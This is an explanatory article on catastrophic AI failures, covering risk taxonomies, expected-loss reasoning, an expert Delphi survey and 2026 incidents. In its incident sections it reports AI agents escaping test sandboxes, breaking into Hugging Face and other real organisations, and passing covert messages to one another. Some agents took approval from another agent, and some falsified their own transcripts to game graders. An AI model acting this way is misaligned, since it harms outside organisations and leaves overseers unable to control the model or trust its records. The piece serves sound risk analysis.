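# Catastrophic failures of AI systems and the regulation that could reduce their risk

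## What counts as a catastrophic AI failure

A catastrophic AI failure is an event in which the malfunction, uncontrolled action or failed safeguard of an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to mass casualties, or to economic or social damage on a comparable scale. Governments discussed AI safety more broadly at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and asked for a shared scientific review of it. In the second edition of that review, the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

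The AI discussed here is general-purpose, so a single program can summarise a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question. It can do all this because its makers trained a model, a large network of adjustable numbers, on enormous collections of text and other data until its outputs became useful. Nobody wrote its behaviour as rules, and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly, which is one reason failures can surprise the people who built the system. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is why few companies do it.

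A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Laws usually define the category by the computing power used in training. The developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own service or operations, such as a bank that builds a customer helpline on a developer's model. Many models now run as AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can run code, search the internet, send an order to a supplier and act on the reply. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person decides what to do with it, but an agent may act on its own error without that check. Bengio and colleagues see heightened risk in agents because people have less chance to step in before an error does damage.

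### Four causes, often in one event

Calling an outcome a failure requires a standard for what should have happened. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people do not want. Misreading an X-ray is a failure of the first kind. If a model gives a would-be poisoner accurate laboratory instructions, it has performed its task well, but a safeguard has failed, meaning a technical or organisational measure that should have prevented or limited the harm.

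In a malfunction, an AI system does its job wrongly, for instance by inventing facts or writing faulty code. Loss of control means that a system acts outside anyone's authority and is, to varying degrees, hard or impossible to stop. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and it counts as an AI failure when a safeguard should have stopped it and did not. Connected systems can also fail together even when every program does exactly what its owner wanted. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

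A single event can fall into several of these categories. In a hypothetical case, a regional electricity company lets an AI agent buy power and switch lines. A saboteur hides a command in a supplier's price sheet, and the filter meant to catch such commands misses it. The agent works from false prices as a result. It also misjudges how much load one line can carry, an error that had gone unnoticed for months. Engineers order it to stop, but it has valid passwords to a backup control system and keeps switching lines. Agents at three neighbouring companies detect the swing in demand and correctly follow their own rules by disconnecting to protect their grids, and several million people lose power in January.

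An investigator could accurately record "sabotage" as the cause of the blackout, but a better filter, a lower load limit, a cut-off switch beyond the agent's reach or a short delay at the neighbouring companies might each have made it smaller. Different organisations would have had to pay for each of these measures. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the general point that safety problems are most likely to end in catastrophe when they occur together.

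There is less agreement on how large the damage has to be. CNAS grades crises by the response they require from a state. An emergency calls for local crisis management and a disaster for a regional effort, while a catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response and at first exceeds what the state can manage. This scale fits the way governments plan, but the same blackout could be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in a poorer one. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, whereas some frontier AI laws start at about a billion dollars of damage. Existential risk is narrower. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the term only for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, most obviously extinction. Much public argument about AI has conflated catastrophic and existential risk, although the probability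 of one is almost no guide to the probability of the other.

### How policy writing has sorted large-scale harm

The early schemes date from the year or two after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when little direct evidence was available, and they drew on invented stories and accidents from other industries. They differ mainly in what they sort by.

Critch and Russell sort catastrophic AI failures by accountability. They use a fault tree, a tool from safety engineering in which an analyst puts the event to avoid at the root and splits it with questions until every possible route to it has a branch. Their questions are whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one body, and whether they acted deliberately. The answers produce six types. The first is diffusion of responsibility, where no single institution is mainly responsible. In the next three, one institution is mainly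 responsible, and either its technology had bigger effects than it expected, the effects were worse than it expected, or it carried on without caring about the harm, which they call wilful indifference. The last two are weaponisation by criminals and by states. Critch and Russell admit that covering every case proves little by itself, since asking whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. Their tree adds harm without a culprit, which a search for the guilty company would miss. But it doesn't separate failures by their engineering causes. A leaked collection of machine-written hate speech and an advice chatbot that became too popular both count as "bigger than expected", although preventing them would require different measures.

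In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues looked at earlier causes and named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race between companies or states, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They match these to intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes. This list treats competition and weak safety culture as sources in their own right, with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as precedents. But a race is a condition rather than an event, and it raises the chance that a company will release a faulty model or a weak safeguard. The four sources therefore overlap, and their probabilities can't simply be added together.

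CNAS pays more attention to the AI system's surroundings. Besides new capabilities and technical faults, its scheme has separate headings for the conditions under which companies develop AI and for the way AI fits into complex systems, which includes automation bias (people's habit of trusting a machine's output), the decay of human skills and tight coupling between parts. The scheme makes deliberate attacks hard to pick out, because it splits them among "dangerous capabilities", "adversarial attacks" and "release and proliferation". Its assessment of the risk is also dated. CNAS wrote in June 2024 that current systems did not yet directly and significantly alter catastrophic risk in any one domain. During 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

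In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use three headings: malicious use, malfunctions (unreliable output as well as loss of control) and systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI across society. Dividing by intent is practical for a regulator because attackers, unlike errors, adapt to defences. The systemic heading is the weakest because its two sections deal with labour markets and human autonomy, so chain reactions between companies' automated systems have no section of their own. The European Union's AI Act also uses "systemic risk" differently, applying it to general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. Its definition would therefore cover much of what the report lists under malicious use and malfunctions.

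The invented blackout lands in several places under every scheme:

| Scheme | Basis of sorting | Where the blackout would go |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Accountability | Criminal weaponisation for the saboteur; diffusion of responsibility for the four companies together |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of the risk | Malicious use; organisational risks for the untested access; rogue AIs for the agent that keeps switching |
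| CNAS | Dimension of safety | Technical safety challenges for the hidden command, the load error and the failed stop; complex systems for the cascade |
| Bengio and colleagues | Intent, and breadth of use | Malicious use; malfunctions; no obvious section for the cascade |

After surveying these and other schemes, Chin called their coverage and categories "fairly subjective" and proposed describing each risk along seven dimensions. These are whether anyone intended the harm, whether the model succeeded or failed at its task, whether a human or an AI acted, whether one agent or several took part, whether the chain of causes was linear or involved feedback loops, whether the harm reached people outside the activity, and whether it was direct or a knock-on effect. This description includes facts that a single label omits, but it still requires judgement. For example, Chin classes the reach of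 chemical and biological attacks as "internalized", meaning that the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity, which is hard to reconcile with an attack on the public.

### Probability, severity and expected loss

A list of possible failures does not tell a regulator which to work on first. For that, two quantities matter: the probability that an event occurs in a given period, and its severity, the size of the harm if it does. Their product is the expected loss, the average cost per period over a very long run. (Where an event can turn out in several ways, the expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability times its cost.)

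Suppose a hotel chain's AI booking system has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a fault that costs $10 million, and the grid agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a blackout that costs $10 billion. The expected loss from each is $1 million a year.

Over ten years, the booking fault has a 65% chance of happening at least once, compared with about 0.1% for the blackout. The hotel chain can learn what the booking fault costs and fix it. But nearly every ten-year record of the grid agent will contain no losses, so an analyst who averages past losses will estimate its cost as zero.

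A few years without a catastrophe rule out only high yearly probabilities. If the yearly probability is *p*, the probability of *n* years in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Twenty such years are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any yearly probability up to about 14%, so the expected loss from a 10-billion-dollar event could be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.4 billion dollars a year. With four such years, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out, the upper limit is about 53%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take some 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same throughout, which is plainly untrue of AI.

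*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) focuses on the difficulty of predicting high-impact AI risks. Nassim Taleb, who studied financial crises, popularised the term "black swan" for an event with three features: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people find it easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that high-impact AI risks are hard to predict because technical progress is itself hard to predict. Larger models and more data have produced new kinds of abilities, sometimes without warning, and new harms can appear in the same way.

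The term "black swan" may overstate how unforeseeable these failures are. Kolt offers the COVID-19 pandemic as an example but notes that Taleb himself objected to calling it a black swan. Similarly, people have already named the AI failures that policy writers discuss and described how they might unfold, so these failures are not unimaginable. They are rare events with little data, which is a somewhat milder problem. There are too few past cases to estimate their probability from, but people can test systems, study near misses and consult experts.

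### The MIT Delphi study

A Delphi study collects a panel's judgments over several rounds. Panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone how the whole panel answered and why, and members may revise their answers in the next round. Anonymity reduces the influence of status and the pressure to conform, and the exchange clears up disagreements that come only from misread definitions. The results are a careful record of what the panel believes, but they do not measure how often anything happens.

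Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, known as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study. The experts worked in universities, companies, government and civil society, and each had at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive publications. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 risks, but experts rated only those within their own expertise, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

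For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific measures, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

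Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human goals.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
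|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

These numbers are high, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them as if the risks were independent. They did not ask for a joint probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10% each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely. The categories also overlap, since an attack with an AI-designed pathogen would plausibly belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

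The choice of panel may push the figures up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) do. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results agree with forecasting platforms within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since a panel figure of 20% would count as agreeing with a forecast of 2%. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced far lower probabilities, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, so they do not directly contradict the panel's figures.

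Several of the 24 risks are also not failures in the sense used here. Power centralisation and unemployment can result from AI that works as its owners intend. But the scale is too coarse for many events that are failures. A loss of 1 billion dollars counts only as "severe", and a loss of 50 billion fits no level, because "severe" stops at 10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at 100 billion.

The most encouraging result is the drop between the two scenarios, about 10 percentage points each for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. It is also the hardest to use, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short. One expert may have pictured strict licensing and another a few voluntary tests, and the experts were not asked which measures would work.

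## AI agents that act outside their instructions

In the invented blackout, the grid agent kept switching lines after engineers ordered it to stop. Real agents exceeded their instructions on a smaller scale in July 2026, when agents at the developer OpenAI broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during security tests. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the developer Anthropic and a British government institute had reported comparable behaviour in their own tests. The testers had asked the agents to attack practice targets, but the agents went on to attack real ones.

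### How a legitimate goal leads to an unauthorised act

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The score is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. For example, a grader may check that a file has the right contents without checking how the agent produced them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a program for a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

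The same habit can do damage when a model has tools. In one of its later training runs, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site with a time stamp of noon on a certain day. The site had no function for setting the time, but the agent had more access to the machine than the task required. It explored, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time stamp. The agent received the reward because the time was correct, and OpenAI discovered what it had done only when reviewing the run afterwards. This small case contains all the elements of the failure: a score that ignored the method, tools and access beyond what the task needed, an unauthorised route, and no one monitoring the agent as it acted.

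Training encourages agents to act outside their instructions most strongly when a task is impossible to complete honestly. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the grader can't tell honest work from cheating. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability *p* and an unauthorised route succeeds with probability *q*, these are also their average scores, so training favours cheating whenever *q* is larger than *p*. If the task has no honest solution, *p* is zero, and a cheat with even a slight chance of working scores higher on average.

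The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term suggests a folk-tale genie that grants a wish as worded, whatever the person meant.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while working on ExploitGym. This test measures whether a model can use a given software flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

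The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer OpenAI let them work on a problem.

The trouble had started in May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on an internal OpenAI service, although OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate. People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the attack.

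| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from a training run | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the internal service | A security alert led staff to the test; they advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its tests |
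| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 10–11 July | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials, then ran their own code on its servers | OpenAI did not notice |
| 12–13 July | Spread through Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Continued to work on OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed an attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were affected |
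| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, link them to Hugging Face and disclose its role |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The staff who responded to the outage in July did not realize that agents were cooperating, although a colleague's team had watched them do it.

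*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack was at its height.

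The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. They went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

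In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including the ones that coordinated the others. Wijk and colleagues think some unexpected outside process killed them. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, so human intervention doesn't fully explain why the attack ended.

### What the agents were after

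OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to score well on their test. OpenAI says a main reason for their actions was to look up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how to fool that check.

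OpenAI's version of the scorer contained no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. An agent could have submitted its flag on the first evening and received full marks. OpenAI's account also includes this mistake, so the difference between the two reports is partly one of emphasis. The difference still matters for prevention, because these agents already had the answers, and hiding answers better would stop only an agent that is looking for them.

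Neither report found agents that set out to hurt anyone, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and carried on. One of them hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took the message as authorisation. A few agents declined to take part, and some tried to obstruct the transfer of private data.

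Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the alterations were small and obvious trials, and in the reasoning they saw, the agents only discussed tricking the automatic scorer, never people. However, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out having missed subtler falsification. OpenAI also chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information, although they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

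### Anthropic's three breaches and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs (about 1 in 23,500), the earliest from April, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

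The tests asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into fictional companies. The instructions said that there was no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the test environment, there was. The three models involved behaved differently once they met evidence that their targets were real:

| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
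|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of one organisation's live data | Recognised a real system and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's network | Considered the possibility, then reasoned that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

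Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published. The newest model behaved best. Anthropic says this is consistent with improvement but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' aims. That is fair for most of each run, since the models had been told to attack and that nothing outside was real. The description fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after recognising a real company.

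The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, found that models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity to 25–28 July, several days after OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face.

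Britain's AISI had deliberately given the seven models it tested access to the internet, Scientific American reports, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. AISI had also switched off filters against misuse. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. Other actions included sending malicious files to real people. AISI knows of no resulting harm and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

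The 8% and 1 in 23,500 figures measure different things, and neither is a rate for agents in ordinary use. AISI's models had an open connection and hard security problems to solve, while Anthropic's figure covers a very large and mixed set of runs, nearly all of which stayed inside the exercise.

### How much control people lost

"Loss of control" can mean anything from an agent ignoring one instruction to human extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research divide it into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control causes permanent harm of the greatest possible severity, such as human extinction.

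One classification of these events uses two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt whatever it has already set off. The border between "deviation" and "bounded loss of control" is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

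All of the July events count as deviations under the threshold that Stix and colleagues had proposed earlier, because the companies' accounts don't suggest losses anywhere near $1.4 billion.

| Event | Severity | Persistence | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's live database against instructions | One company's data | Low; people regained control easily | Deviation |
| AISI's tests | No known harm | Low; contained about an hour after discovery | Deviation |
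| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations | Low once known, but unknown for up to three months | Deviation |
| Hugging Face breach | Parts of two companies' systems and one cloud customer's application | Moderate; agents regained access after a rebuild | Deviation |

The Hugging Face breach exposes a weakness in the scheme. To plot scenarios from earlier writing, Stix and colleagues used an estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios lacked the detail to measure persistence separately. Their chart therefore shows any event with a low economic cost as easy to stop. At OpenAI, agents caused modest damage but returned to the internet within two days of a rebuild meant to shut them out. A regulator who ranked events by cost alone would overlook how hard the agents were to contain.

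Their survey also shows how heavily earlier writing had focused on extreme cases. From 130 works, they extracted 12 scenarios concrete enough for a cost estimate, and the least costly came to about $30 billion.

### From break-ins to catastrophe

IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a takeover would be bounded loss of control on the Apollo scale and would count as catastrophic in the MIT study.

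Misconfigured tests explain Anthropic's breaches well but the others poorly. AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI describes an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents coincided. That combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own investigation found agents cheating, probing their surroundings and passing notes in training runs from May onwards, some of them on routine tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

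The damage was limited mostly because the agents were pursuing only a test score. They held credentials and administrator rights that an attacker bent on destruction could have used to do far more harm. That possibility is weaker evidence than a record of actual losses, but it does show that the damage from the July events is a poor guide to the damage from the next incident.

The strongest reply is that tests differ from ordinary use. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell, in the largest reduction by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic likewise states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Both are companies' claims about their own products, and OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary. Even at a much lower rate, a large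 number of runs could produce many break-ins. If 1 run in 23,500 went wrong in testing and safeguards made this 100 times rarer, a billion runs would still produce about 425 break-ins. The real rate in everyday work may be far lower, because few customers ask for a break-in. However, developers use their most capable models internally before release, often without the full set of safeguards, and the Hugging Face attack began during such internal use.

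In July, OpenAI's agents stopped when the company stopped the tests, because they ran on its computers. Amodei's forecast requires a botnet that could survive such a step. It would need either copies of the model on other hardware, which takes a lot of specialised computing power, or simple malicious programs that keep working without a model. Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere. The agents at Hugging Face did leave a program that accepted further orders, but the company locked them out within two days. IBTimes UK cites unnamed cybersecurity experts who doubt that an AI botnet could take over the internet, because the internet's infrastructure is so fragmented and the botnet would need so many resources.

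Stix and colleagues describe a slower path to the same outcome. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to put increasingly capable agents into power grids, armed forces and other critical settings, with wider access each time. An ordinary malfunction could then start a disaster, even if developers had solved the problem of giving models the right goals. Because this argument does not depend on a date, it is more robust than Amodei's and harder to refute.

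The July events are strong evidence that capable agents will break into real systems without anyone intending it, and that companies can take days or months to find out, but they are weak evidence for losses in the hundreds of billions within a year. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The period covered by Amodei's forecast ends in September 2027.

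### Permissions, isolation, monitoring and approval

Engineers can limit what an agent can do, regardless of where its goals come from. Under the principle of least privilege, an old security rule, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. Stix and colleagues apply this rule to agents, but first ask whether the agent needs a given tool at all. A bookkeeping agent, for example, may need to read invoices but not to pay them. But somebody has to predict what each job requires, and an agent with too little access fails at legitimate work.

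Restricting an agent's access too tightly can also lead it to act outside its instructions. In the spreadsheet case, the task referred to documents online, but OpenAI had blocked the internet, so the agent had no honest way to finish and tried to get out of its restricted environment. OpenAI is now expanding the use of graders that reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken. Suppose such a report earns a score of *r*, with *p* and *q* defined as in the earlier calculation. Stopping earns a higher expected score than cheating if *r* is larger than *q*. But if the grader cannot distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, stopping also earns a higher expected score than honest work on every task where *p* is below *r*. With *r* at 0.2, the agent would learn to give up on problems that it could solve 15% of the time. The reward avoids this side effect only if the grader can identify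 impossible tasks, and often nobody knows whether a difficult research problem can be solved.

Isolation keeps an agent's mistakes inside a closed environment, but complete isolation is rarely practical because agents need software and data from outside. OpenAI's sandboxes had an opening to the outside, a service for installing software, and the agents went through it. The company has since removed that service and put two separate layers of network control around high-risk work. It reports significant cost and delays to its research, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked the new controls. Isolation also makes tests less realistic. AISI had left the internet connection open because testers can't see how an agent would behave online if it is cut off.

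Monitoring is meant to catch failures early when other barriers don't hold. At OpenAI, a second AI system now reads the agents' written reasoning and actions and alerts staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made this calculation after using hindsight to improve its monitors, so the result may overstate how well they work. Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and agents had already begun to falsify theirs.

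Running a monitor mostly takes human attention. Suppose a monitor catches every real break-in and wrongly flags only 1 run in 1,000. Over Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms and 6 real ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be real. People who get many false alarms learn to take alarms less seriously. OpenAI has tried to counter this by expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the June alert might have ended the test if the system had graded it as severe. The rule will also stop some harmless experiments.

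A developer can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records, sending money or publishing software. This could have kept Claude's malicious package off the internet. But the agent then has to wait until someone is available, and a person who receives fifty requests a day may soon approve them without reading them. OpenAI's commercial coding product reduces this burden by having another model review risky actions first and pass only some of them to the user. The agent that hesitated at Hugging Face waited for permission but accepted it from another agent, so approval also has to arrive through a channel that agents cannot write to.

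## Shared components that fail everywhere at once

Permissions, isolation and monitoring limit what one company's agents can do. They help less when many organisations depend on the same AI model, cloud service or software update, because one flaw can stop all of them on the same day. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. In the invented blackout, each of the four electricity companies ran a different agent. If they had all bought the same one, every control room would have had the same error about how much load a line can carry, and the grid could have failed without a saboteur.

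### Ten hospitals and one tool

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI tool to sort emergency patients, and each tool fails on 1% of days. If the tools are independent, the probability that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10<sup>−20</sup>. Such a day would occur roughly once in 20 million times the age of the universe. If the hospitals share one such tool, it fails at all ten on 1% of days, or three to four days a year.

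The average number of failures is the same in both cases, about 36 hospital-days a year, so a regulator who checked each hospital's record separately would see no difference. But a hospital that fails alone can send its ambulances to neighbouring hospitals. If a lone failure costs $1 million and a simultaneous failure of all ten costs $100 million, the expected loss is about $100,000 a day with independent tools and $1 million a day with the shared one.

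Most real cases lie between these two. If nine-tenths of each hospital's failures have local causes and one-tenth come from a shared component, that component fails on 0.1% of days, so all ten hospitals' tools fail together about once every three years. This is ten times rarer than with a fully shared tool, but 10<sup>17</sup> times more likely than if the tools were independent. The small shared part accounts for almost all the risk of joint failure, and hospitals may know little about it if it belongs to a supplier's supplier.

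The best-known precedent, which did not involve AI, is the faulty update that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released in July 2024. It crashed computers running Microsoft Windows and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world. The US Congressional Research Service noted that the update hit less than 1% of Windows machines, according to Business Standard. The update did so much damage because organisations that millions of people rely on had the same supplier.

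### Different models, same mistakes

People quickly notice when a computer crashes, but an AI model can also keep running and give every customer the same wrong answer. After a bad update, for example, the triage tool in all ten hospitals might rate one kind of stroke as minor, and a doctor who checked with a neighbouring hospital would see the same rating there. Buying from different developers helps only if their models fail on different cases.

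*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

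Part of that agreement may be harmless. If a test's answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error. The 60% figure also measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both will fail on the same patient. That second rate matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. If each model errs on 5% of cases independently, both err on 0.25%. If half of their errors are shared, both err on at least 2.5%, and the check misses at least ten times as many mistakes.

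### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI can also expose a weakness in a component that many systems already share. Millions of websites run the programming language PHP on their servers. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Every PHP installation that served web requests was vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

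IT Masters Mag's *Parches para PHP2Shell* reports that researchers at OpenAI and the security companies Calif and Wiz found the flaws. Wiz's researchers said that the flaws were decades old, but that proving they could be exploited took a chain of steps at the edge of human ability. They said frontier models had substantially lowered that barrier. Wiz was describing its own discovery, but the age of the flaws does suggest that people had struggled to find them unaided.

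Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider taking their systems offline if they could not install the fix immediately, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports, citing the World Economic Forum, that the emergency affected banks, airlines, telecoms companies and government services, as well as Wikipedia and parts of the BBC. A flaw in one shared component forced thousands of organisations to interrupt their work within the same few hours, before anyone had confirmed a successful attack.

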